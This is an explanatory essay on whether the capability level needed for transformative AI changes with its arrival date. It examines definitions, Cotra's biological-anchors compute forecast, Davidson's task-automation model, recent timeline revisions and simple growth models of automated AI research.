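# Does the capability threshold for transformative AI depend on when it arrives?

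## What "transformative" means and what independence from the date would mean

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters mostly ask when it will arrive. To answer, they first have to say how capable an AI system must be to have that effect, and they usually assume this threshold is the same whatever the date. If the threshold changes with the date, such a forecast can give the wrong year, and a plan that suits an early arrival may not suit a late one. Whether it changes depends partly on facts about AI and the economy and partly on how "transformative" is defined.

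### Definitions by effect

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roughly, he meant AI that sets off a transition on the scale of humanity's move to farming or to industry, or a larger one. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which a system meets by fitting any one of three descriptions:

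- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- It could be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

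In Karnofsky's definition, the jobs test hardly depends on the date, but the science test could depend on it a good deal. The jobs test uses a fixed list of tasks, so almost the only outside condition that affects it is what a human worker costs. The science test refers to whatever important technology remains to be developed, which changes as people develop it.

"Transformative" also covers changes of very different sizes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides them into three levels, all involving practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources of its time. Narrowly transformative AI could bring such change to a single domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. The middle level, called simply "transformative AI" in the paper, could change most important aspects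 of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could do that and also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's threshold is at the radical level. Someone who has electricity in mind is therefore asking about a much lower threshold than Karnofsky's, and will reasonably expect AI to reach it sooner.

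Transformative AI has also been defined by a numerical threshold. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) defined it as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in 50% or more of economically useful work. When they surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018, they asked what share of "human tasks" AI could do, meaning tasks that somebody currently pays a person to do, and kept the word "transformative" out of the questions. They conceded that the field had no consensus on how much social change should count as transformative.

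A threshold defined as a share of work automated depends on which year's work is counted. In a footnote to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on the computation needed to train a transformative system, Ajeya Cotra (2020) remarks that technology has already automated most of the labour people did in 1500, which was mostly farming. Measured against the work of 1500, machines passed the 50% mark long ago, and people found other things to do. If the list of work is updated every year, the threshold moves further away as machines approach it, because employers stop paying people for the tasks that machines have taken over, and those tasks drop off the list. If the list is fixed, the threshold doesn't move, though it may become less relevant to the economy of later decades.

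Definitions based on growth rates have the same problem. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra took transformative AI to mean a tenfold acceleration, with the world economy doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives her threshold as growth in gross world product of roughly 20–30% a year. At today's growth rate, the two definitions roughly agree. But if weaker AI systems first raised growth to 6% a year, a tenfold acceleration would mean 60% growth, while a fixed threshold of 30% would stay the same. The capability required under the tenfold definition would then rise only because the baseline had changed. It only makes sense to ask whether the required capability really depends on the arrival date once the growth threshold is fixed.

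### Definitions by capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the best-known term defined by capability, usually means a system that matches or exceeds humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collects several definitions in its short overview *AGI*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every skilled one. The overview also lists definitions by economic effect, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP, so a speaker who says "AGI" may have either sort of definition in mind.

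The opposite confusion also occurs. The organisers of a 2025 conference on the economics of transformative AI asked economists to assume that the technology existed and to work out its effect on the economy. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that one description the organisers offered was the "country of geniuses in a data center" of Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. That phrase describes what the systems can do, not their economic effect.

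Neither AGI nor transformative AI guarantees the other. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be mostly the less restrictive term, and imagined systems that speed up science enormously while lacking many human abilities. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, adds the example of narrow AI that revolutionises the production and distribution of energy. Conversely, a system could match people at nearly every cognitive task and still change little for a long time if firms could not reorganise around it or the law kept it out of the jobs that mattered.

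Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for this last possibility in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025). They argue that even OpenAI's definition, which reads like a description of a system, describes the state of the world. For example, whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so no laboratory test of the system alone could settle the question.

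### The threshold as a function of the date

A little notation keeps the two sorts of definition apart. Let c stand for the capability of an AI system and W(t) for the state of the world at date t, including its capital, firms, laws, computers, defences and earlier AI systems. Let I(c, W(t)) be the size of the effect that a system of capability c would have if people deployed it in that world. Choose a fixed mark m, here an effect as large as that of the industrial revolution. The capability threshold is then

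c*(t) = the smallest c for which I(c, W(t)) ≥ m.

An impact definition fixes the effect at m and allows the required capability, c*(t), to vary with the date t. Under a capability definition, the capability is fixed at c and the effect, I(c, W(t)), varies.

Invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the effect is simply capability multiplied by the readiness of the world, and the mark is 100. In a world with readiness 2, the threshold is 50. Twenty years later readiness has risen to 4, and the threshold has fallen to 25. Now let "AGI" mean a capability of exactly 40. In the earlier world AGI has an effect of 80 and falls short of transformative; in the later one the same system has an effect of 160 and clears the mark easily. Two forecasters could agree on every one of these numbers and still seem to disagree about whether the bar had moved, because one was tracking AGI and the other transformative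 AI. (Readiness pushes the threshold down here only because of how the example is built. A change in the world could equally push it up.)

The notation leaves at least two choices open. First, c is a single number, but systems with the same average ability can be good at different things. Second, "would have" does not specify how long the effect may take. Convergence Analysis distinguishes the date on which developers finish a transformative system from the date on which it transforms society. If m is an eventual effect, slow adoption does not by itself raise the threshold. Cotra's version in the Filan interview is stricter, since a system dropped into the world of that day would have to double the economy within a couple of years. Under a deadline like that, a world that adopts technology slowly needs a more capable system to get the same effect.

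Kapoor and Narayanan would object to the whole construction. They deny that any capability threshold leads to sudden impacts, and they hold that people can only recognise AGI in retrospect. If steam power were all it took, they remark, the Roman Empire would have had an industrial revolution. The definition of c*(t) is compatible with most of this, because it requires only that some level of capability reach the mark in the world as it stands, whether or not the effect jumps at that level. Where no level would reach it, as perhaps in Rome, the threshold has no finite value. In this notation, they hold that W matters far more to the effect than c does. If they are right, the threshold varies with the date, perhaps enormously. The definition does less to answer their point about hindsight, because a threshold can exist without anyone being able to measure it beforehand.

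### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The threshold does not depend on the date" can mean any of three things.

- **Constant threshold.** c*(t) has the same value at every date.
- **Safe simplification.** A forecasting model may treat the threshold as constant, because doing so does not distort its answer much.
- **Equal risk.** The danger on crossing the threshold, say the probability of a catastrophe, is the same whenever the crossing happens.

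Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. An analogy is a coastal town behind a sea wall, where the sea rises every year. The sea level stands for AI capability, the top of the wall for the threshold, and the first flood for the arrival of transformative AI.

Suppose first that the wall never changes, so the constant threshold holds. The town's forecaster measures sea level with a gauge on a sinking pier, so the reading that corresponds to the top of the wall rises every year. If he treats that reading as constant, he gets the date of the flood wrong, and the safe simplification fails. Families also keep moving in behind the wall, so a later flood does more damage, and equal risk fails too.

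Now suppose he has a good gauge, but the wall settles by a centimetre over the century, so the threshold is no longer constant. If experts' projections of the sea level for that century differ by half a metre, he can safely ignore the centimetre. The damage a flood would do still grows with every new house.

Finally, suppose the town raises the wall by a metre halfway through the century. This changes the threshold, and a forecaster who ignores the extra metre could be wrong by decades. But if the town also moves enough homes uphill that the first flood does the same damage in any year, equal risk holds even though the threshold has changed.

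Training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a system, is a close counterpart in AI to the sinking gauge. Forecasters often measure progress by it, but better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation, so the computation needed to reach a fixed capability threshold falls as algorithms improve. Cotra therefore states her computing requirement for the algorithms of 2020.

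Of the three, equal risk is the easiest to assume by accident. A model that uses a fixed threshold to forecast the arrival year need not include any measure of danger. Even if its forecasts are accurate, that is no evidence that the danger is the same whenever the threshold is reached.

### Causal and evidential dependence

There are also two quite different ways for the threshold to go together with the date. The sea wall shows both.

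Suppose the council adds a course of stone to the sea wall every ten years. The sea must then rise higher to cause a flood in the fifth decade than in the first, because the wall is taller. In AI, this kind of causal dependence means that the world or the systems change over time, and that these changes alter the required capability level or the risk.

Suppose instead that nobody ever changes the wall, but the records are lost and nobody knows its height. The townspeople think it is equally likely to be low or high. The chance of a flood within fifty years is 80% with a low wall and 20% with a high one. The townspeople should therefore put the probability of a low wall at 80% if a flood comes within fifty years, and at 20% if it doesn't. The flood's timing is evidence about the wall's height, although the height never changes. Under evidential dependence, the arrival date of transformative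 AI is likewise evidence about the threshold but doesn't change it.

Causal dependence means that c*(t) changes with t within a single history. Evidential dependence can arise even if c*(t) is constant within every possible history, because histories with an early arrival are disproportionately those with a low threshold.

Cotra used this kind of evidential reasoning when she set her estimates. She told Filan that she gave less weight to the possibility that a transformative model was already cheap to train. If one cost a million dollars, somebody would very likely have built it, so the absence of such a model was evidence against a requirement that low. It was not evidence against a cost of $30 billion, because at that price she was indifferent about whether somebody would already have built one. This argument does not imply that the requirement rose while nobody met it.

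The distinction matters most to anyone considering a delay. The absence of transformative AI during a deliberate pause in AI development would not be evidence of a high threshold, because the pause itself would have held capabilities down. The pause could raise or lower the threshold only through other changes that happened in the meantime.

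## How forecasting models hold the required level fixed

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, is the best-known forecast that treats the threshold as fixed. She narrowed the question to a single trained model that would be transformative if people ran many copies of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a visual guide to the report in 2022 that divides the forecast into two halves. The first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and the second estimates when a developer could afford that much computation. Every assumption about how capable the system has to be is in the first half, and only the second half involves dates.

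Cotra wanted a fixed target for a practical reason. She told Filan that the obvious alternative, plotting what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today and extending the line, would lead to endless arguments about the vertical axis. Some held that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, which put the goal a thousand years off. Others held that vision, hearing, motor control and language were solved and only had to be combined. People can at least count computation, and the human brain is one example of how much a general intelligence uses.

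### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra took her figure for the brain's computation from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, whose central estimate was about 1e15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) FLOP per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. The brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so computation inside neurons would dominate the total only if each neuron required over a thousand times as much computation as each synapse.

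Cotra made two opposing adjustments to get from the brain to a transformative model. The model need not do everything a brain does, which she thought might reduce the computation required by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be worse than evolution's, and she estimated that this would increase it by a factor of roughly 100. Eyes, for instance, have far more effective megapixels than cameras and take far fewer resources to make. The net result is a model ten times the size of the brain, running at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much material as a person handles in one second, say three or four words of text, so running the same model faster doesn't change the figure.

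From this she derived the number of parameters, the values set during training. In typical neural networks, each parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 operations per input. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. These ranges imply between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Her central value is 3e14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

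That leaves the training data. Bigger networks need more of it, and each piece costs more if the model has to act for a long time before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra calls that stretch of time the effective horizon length. For a model that predicts the next word, it is about a second. For one that works through a hard mathematics problem and then looks up the answer, it might be an hour. Her formula combines all of this:

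training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants, estimated from theory and experiments, that say how fast the need for data grows with the size of the network. K·P^α is the number of data points, each of them one horizon long.

One of Cotra's smaller examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with F = 1e11 and P = 3e9. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion data points, so training takes 1e11 × 3,600 × 65 billion, or about 2e25 FLOP. That would have cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

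H is the largest uncertainty for a transformative model. Cotra considered any value from one second to several years plausible and divided the range into three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Range of H | Median H | Median training requirement with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP |
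| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP |

The training requirement in the bottom row is ten million times the one in the top row, but both rows describe a system that meets the same standard. The range reflects uncertainty about how hard it is to train a system of a given ability, and isn't evidence about whether the required ability will change.

Cotra added three estimates based on other biological quantities. A human brain performs about 1e24 FLOP before adulthood, and Cotra adjusted this "lifetime anchor" to a median requirement of about 1e28. A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes would need about 3e33. Repeating all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons would take about 1e41. According to Epoch AI, she gave 65% of the weight to the three hypotheses in the table, 25% to these three, and 10% to the possibility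 that none of the amounts would be enough. The combined estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

### Where the date comes in

To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra projected three quantities forward. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Hardware improves too, so that a dollar buys twice as much computation about every two and a half years. Finally, developers spend more on their largest training run, up to a ceiling of roughly 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The transformative model becomes affordable in the first year Y for which

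R ÷ A(Y) ≤ D(Y) × S(Y)

R, the training requirement with 2020 methods, is the only term that does not depend on Y. A(Y) is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, D(Y) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and S(Y) is the most a developer would spend.

Suppose that building a particular system required 1e33 FLOP in 2020, and that this requirement halved every two and a half years. By 2030 it would have halved four times, so a developer could build the same system with a sixteenth of the computation, about 6e31 FLOP.

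The cost falls faster than that, because hardware gets cheaper as well. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the price in Cotra's video-game example, 1e33 FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion in 2020. If the price of computation also halves every two and a half years, the cost falls by a factor of 256 by 2030, to $39 trillion. It drops below $1 trillion, which is near Cotra's ceiling on spending, in about 2037. The only facts about the world of 2037 that affect this calculation are the price of computation and how much of it a developer will buy.

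Cotra also let the date affect the requirement by lowering the probability that no amount of computation would be enough, from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100, to allow for breakthroughs in method. She wrote that short horizons are more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020, because researchers will build up the infrastructure and know-how to train long-horizon skills with short-horizon feedback, and that a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons over time. That would make the training requirement fall faster, but the capability at the end of training would be the same.

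Cotra's figure for 2020 may not be specific to that year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander passed on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. The objection is that Cotra's adjustment from brain to model rests largely on comparisons that have little to do with the state of machine learning, such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. The same comparisons would have given much the same number 20 years earlier or later. If the number properly described the methods of 2000, then halving it every two and a half years would make the true requirement for 2020 lower by a factor of 256.

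Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this. Cotra had at least partly noticed it, since she had already told Filan in 2021 that the approach was "kind of timeless". She said she had made the distribution wide enough to absorb ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction. At the rate she assumed, ten years of progress is a factor of about 16, which is small compared with the rest of her uncertainty.

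### A system dropped into the world of 2020

R is based on the level of capability that would have been transformative in the world when Cotra was writing. Her condition was that AI would make the economy of "today" grow ten times faster, which for a model trained in 2020 meant doubling the economy by about 2024.

She could see two ways to do it. The model might take over so many jobs that large parts of the economy began to grow at a pace set by the faster thinking of AI workers. Or it might make research on some other powerful technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, much more than ten times faster, so that people could develop and deploy it within a couple of years. Either way, she argued, the model would have to learn unfamiliar work about as efficiently as a person does, because its training data could not have covered all of that work.

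Cotra doubted that existing training methods could match human learning directly. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had processed about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years but was still much less useful than a human in almost every job that involves language. Developers might therefore have to train a model in the skill of learning itself. She suspected that this would need long horizons, since evolution had shaped human learning over generations that lasted months or years. Requiring very fast growth in the 2020 economy thus leads towards the highest compute estimate in the table, because it calls for efficient learning. A model without that skill might do more in a world where firms had already divided their work into short pieces that are easy to check.

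Cotra estimated c*(2020), the capability threshold in the world of 2020, and then worked out when people could afford to build a system that meets it. Strictly, a forecast of arrival in 2045 needs c*(2045). Fixing the world at 2020 leaves out later changes that could each move the threshold: how many copies of a system the available computers can run, what machinery and laws are in place when it arrives, which other technologies are close to completion, and how much weaker AI has already sped up growth.

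The omission matters less than it might because Cotra's benchmark was a virtual human who could do the range of things a remote worker does about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a worker would be sufficient for a transformation, though not quite necessary. Her confidence came partly from economic growth models, which made explosive growth look plausible once AI could automate most of what people do. She also did not think the benchmark was far too high, because she believed that something much less capable than a person in many respects would not have transformed the world of 2020.

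Human abilities will be about the same in 2045 as they were in 2020, so a requirement measured against them stays fixed. A level that was sufficient in 2020 also remains sufficient as long as the world gets no harder to transform. In that case, the true threshold can only stay the same or fall, so any error from holding it fixed makes the forecast too late. Epoch AI likewise calls training one big model by brute force a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method even though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

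This is a good argument for a fixed threshold, but it argues against change in only one direction, and the threshold could still rise. Suppose that by 2045 a patchwork of weaker systems already does most remote work. A virtual worker that would have doubled the economy of 2020 within a few years might then add little, so the capability that would have been sufficient in 2020 would no longer be enough.

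A footnote in Epoch AI's guide suggests that Cotra would have used the same biological anchors even if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently. If so, the tenfold growth mark in her definition has little influence on the forecast date. Bio Anchors is then close to a forecast of roughly human-level AI, plus a judgment that such AI would have transformed the world of 2020.

### Davidson's fixed list of tasks

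Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy builds on Bio Anchors and defines its milestones by the work AI could do. He looked at the period between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can readily perform all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that somebody could do remotely, so a plumber's work includes some. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from changing their workflows to use the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

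Davidson admits that his choice of 20% was fairly arbitrary. He thought that a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could take AI past 5%, and that at 50% AI might already have a roughly transformative effect. About half of the world's roughly $100 trillion GDP went to human labour, so AI able to do a fifth of that work could add around $10 trillion a year.

Davidson then estimated how much effective compute each milestone requires. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so if the software of 2025 is ten times as efficient as that of 2020, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. His median requirement for AI that can do every cognitive task is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do 20% of them needs 10,000 times less, or about 1e32, though he thought the gap could be anywhere from a factor of ten to a factor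 of 100 million. He interpolated the requirements for the percentages in between.

Davidson mainly changed how quickly AI approaches the required level. Cotra had algorithms and hardware improve along set curves, whereas in Davidson's simulation they improve faster as investment rises and as AI does more of the research. Largely for this reason, his median date for full cognitive automation is 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors, although he used the same distribution of training requirements. In his model, weaker AI systems help AI reach the threshold sooner but don't change its level.

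Fixed weights, like a fixed list of work, keep the milestone from moving further away as machines take over tasks. Suppose that bookkeeping made up 20% of the value of cognitive work in 2020, and that AI can do all of it and nothing else. By Davidson's measure, this is 20%-AI. Once AI does the bookkeeping, its price collapses, and ten years later it may account for only 2% of what people pay for. Anyone who updated the weights every year would then report that AI could do 2% of the work, although it could still do everything it did before. Economists call this shrinking share a Baumol effect, and Davidson expected it.

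A system that can do every task scores 100% whatever the weights, so the result at that level depends on which tasks are on the list. Davidson concedes in a footnote that the economy has no literally fixed set of tasks, that people keep introducing new ones, and that AI will contribute to this. A system that could do everything on the list for 2020 might therefore be unable to do everything people do in 2040. In his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson adds to Cotra's remark about the farm work of 1500 that the methods that automated most of such early work come nowhere near automating all of it.

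The word "readily" also makes these percentages depend on the date. Whether a task is profitable to automate, and whether a firm can reorganise its work within a year, depends on wages, the price of computing and how firms are organised at the time. The same AI system could count as 15%-AI in one decade and 20%-AI in the next. Davidson's simulation tracks one such condition, the computing power available to run copies of the AI, but otherwise ties each percentage to a fixed amount of effective compute, whatever the state of the economy. He stated that the percentages measure what AI could do, and he expected actual deployment to take years longer.

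### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's original median for transformative AI was 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to about 2040, partly by lowering the bar to AI that can automate AI research. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander reviewed the original forecast and judged that a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible, since most people in the debate now expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

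He traced the error to the rates of progress. His figures come from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which uses measured data that neither Cotra nor Davidson had. They expected the effective compute of the largest training runs to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to roughly 600-fold and 140,000-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, though they left out the trend towards longer training runs. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year but which became 200% more efficient.

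Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise the training of a transformative model when nobody has ever trained one. Later research suggested a faster rate instead, because measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the 2012 benchmark was an easy one. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

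The way she handled uncertainty made the mistake harder to notice. Her calculation allowed for 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the training requirement, but used only one value per year for each of algorithms, prices and spending. Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised this and expected faster algorithmic progress. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he considered 2025–2040 the most likely period for transformative AI.

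When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030 without any change in the threshold. This doesn't show that the threshold was right. Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors match how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it feels as if it still has to go, but that is an impression. The new date agrees with what other forecasters now expect, but there is no observed arrival to check it against. Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted that a change of paradigm would overtake the model, and Alexander notes that none has yet.

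GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28, but the world economy is not doubling every two or three years. This is only weak evidence against the lowest estimates of the compute required, because Cotra's condition allows a system a couple of years to have its effect. At the same rate, training runs would reach the short-horizon median of 1e31 in about 2028.

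Scott Alexander argues more directly on Astral Codex Ten that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, which rules out the short-horizon hypothesis. This conflates two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is how long a model must act during training before it gets useful feedback, while Alexander's is the length of the tasks a trained system can complete. If a model trained on quick feedback can handle long tasks, Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis becomes more likely.

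The faster growth strengthens the practical case for treating the threshold as constant. If some change in the world multiplied the training requirement by ten, it would delay arrival by about one year at the measured rate, compared with 1.8 years at the rate Cotra and Davidson expected. A larger change in the threshold would still matter. If 20%-AI were enough for a transformation, the requirement would fall by Davidson's factor of 10,000, and transformative AI would arrive about four years earlier at the measured rate, or seven years earlier at the expected rate.

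Faster progress also undermines Cotra's reply to the objection that her estimate is timeless. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, misdating her starting figure by ten years would make it wrong by a factor of nearly 60,000, whereas she allowed for a factor of about 16. The error would be in how much computation a given capability took in 2020, and it would distort the forecast even if the capability required never changed.

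## Automated AI research as the threshold

Cotra's virtual remote worker had to speed up the economy of its day, so the threshold depended on the state of that economy. The best argument for a fixed threshold is that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can help build better AI, which then does the research better still. This would happen inside a few companies, so it should make little difference how far other firms have digitised or reorganised around AI.

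The argument has five premises:

1. The capability needed to automate AI research is the same at any date.
2. Automating it would make AI progress many times faster.
3. The faster progress would keep itself going, even though the remaining ideas would be harder to find.
4. The laboratories would already have the chips, money and staff they needed, so they would not have to wait for the wider economy to supply them.
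5. The resulting systems would be capable enough to transform the world whatever state it was in.

If all five hold, the threshold is the level at which AI can automate AI research, in 2047 as much as in 2027.

### Cotra's lower bar

Cotra moved towards this view in 2022. She had thought that a transformative model must do almost everything a remote worker does. She now thought it would probably be enough to automate most tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, provided that this made AI progress many times faster. In her simplified example, people need ten years of work to get from some point to an AI scientist. If AI systems that speed up AI development tenfold appear at that point, the same work takes one year.

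Cotra expected this threshold to be lower because one field should be easier to automate than all of them. She also expected training to be cheaper, because there is a lot of code to learn from and a program contains much of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment. Her main reason for expecting long and expensive training had been that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. She dropped that reason because she now thought less adaptable coding models could speed up AI research first, and that efficient learning would come later.

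Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and her probability for 2050 from 50% to 60%. The lower threshold accounts for only part of this. She put it first in a list of reasons ordered roughly by importance, but the others included faster progress than she had expected and a correction to her estimate of the price of computation, which had been nearly ten times too high.

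Cotra lowered her estimate of the threshold, c*(t), at every date, but nothing in her argument implies that the threshold itself changed. AI able to automate machine-learning research would have sped up that research in 2020 as well. In her revised view, the threshold depends more on conditions inside AI laboratories than on conditions in the economy at large.

### Revisions by Kokotajlo and Greenblatt

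Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, made a similar revision in April 2026. His group forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. The group ties this milestone to a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system can complete at a given success rate. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80%-success horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

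This too was a change of estimate. Kokotajlo kept the same definition of an automated coder but changed his view of which test result corresponds to it. That had a modest effect on his date, because going from a one-year horizon to a three-year horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the four months per doubling he now assumes. His median moved more than a year earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also raised his estimate of how fast horizons are growing.

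By August the AI Futures Project had concluded that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and the level needed for an automated coder at 20. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take about 21 months.

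Ryan Greenblatt's revision is harder to classify. In early 2026, he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had raised his probability of full automation of AI research and development (R&D) by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit under 30%. He had underestimated how well AI performs on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. An AI system can write its own tests for such a task and keep revising the program until it passes, so mistakes along the way rarely ruin the result. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's standard set, but he now thought they were about 20 times as long.

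He described part of this change as learning that AI is more useful at a lower level of capability. Most of that is again a change in his estimate. But he also found that models did considerably more with better scaffolding, the software around a model that divides up a job, passes instructions between copies and keeps them working. Scaffolding improves over time, which lowers the level that the trained model has to reach. The threshold itself therefore falls if c measures the trained model alone. If c measures the model together with its scaffolding, the improvement raises capability and leaves the threshold unchanged.

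Greenblatt doubts that skill at easily checked tasks is enough to automate AI research. Testing ideas often requires expensive experiments, and someone with good judgment has to choose which ones to run. He thought AI was at least several years from matching top experts' research taste, their sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. In August the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

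Time horizons make a poor fixed threshold unless the forecaster also specifies the kind of task and the success rate. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt thought that AI research might speed up substantially once AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He expected AI to reach that level in about four years. By March 2026, he thought that public models could already do easily checked tasks of a month or more half the time, but that their horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

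### When progress feeds on itself

Even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee that progress kept accelerating. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI systems achieve with a given amount of computation. A simple growth equation is

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

R is research effort, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes 100 times as efficient, the same research effort improves it at a tenth of the original rate.

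Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. More efficient software lets those computers run more copies of the AI, so the amount of research labour grows in proportion to S. Twice as much labour usually produces less than twice as much progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers. To allow for this, let R = S^α, with α below 1. Leaving out constants,

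growth rate of S = S^(α − β)

Progress accelerates if α is greater than β, because the returns to extra research effort then outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. It slows if α is smaller than β.

If α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each tenfold improvement doubles the growth rate, since 10^0.3 is about 2. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months. If α is 0.3 instead, each tenfold improvement takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before, even though AI still does all the research. Even when α = 0.8, acceleration must eventually end, because software cannot become infinitely efficient.

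### METR's model of February 2026

Thomas Kwa added people, computers and partial automation to this equation in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Two formulas, slightly rearranged here, do most of the work:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

- L is the amount of human research labour.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the rest, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten.
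- C is computing power, so C × S is the effective compute of the best AI.
- α and ζ measure how much additional labour and computing power add to research.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research tasks.
- v measures how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows.

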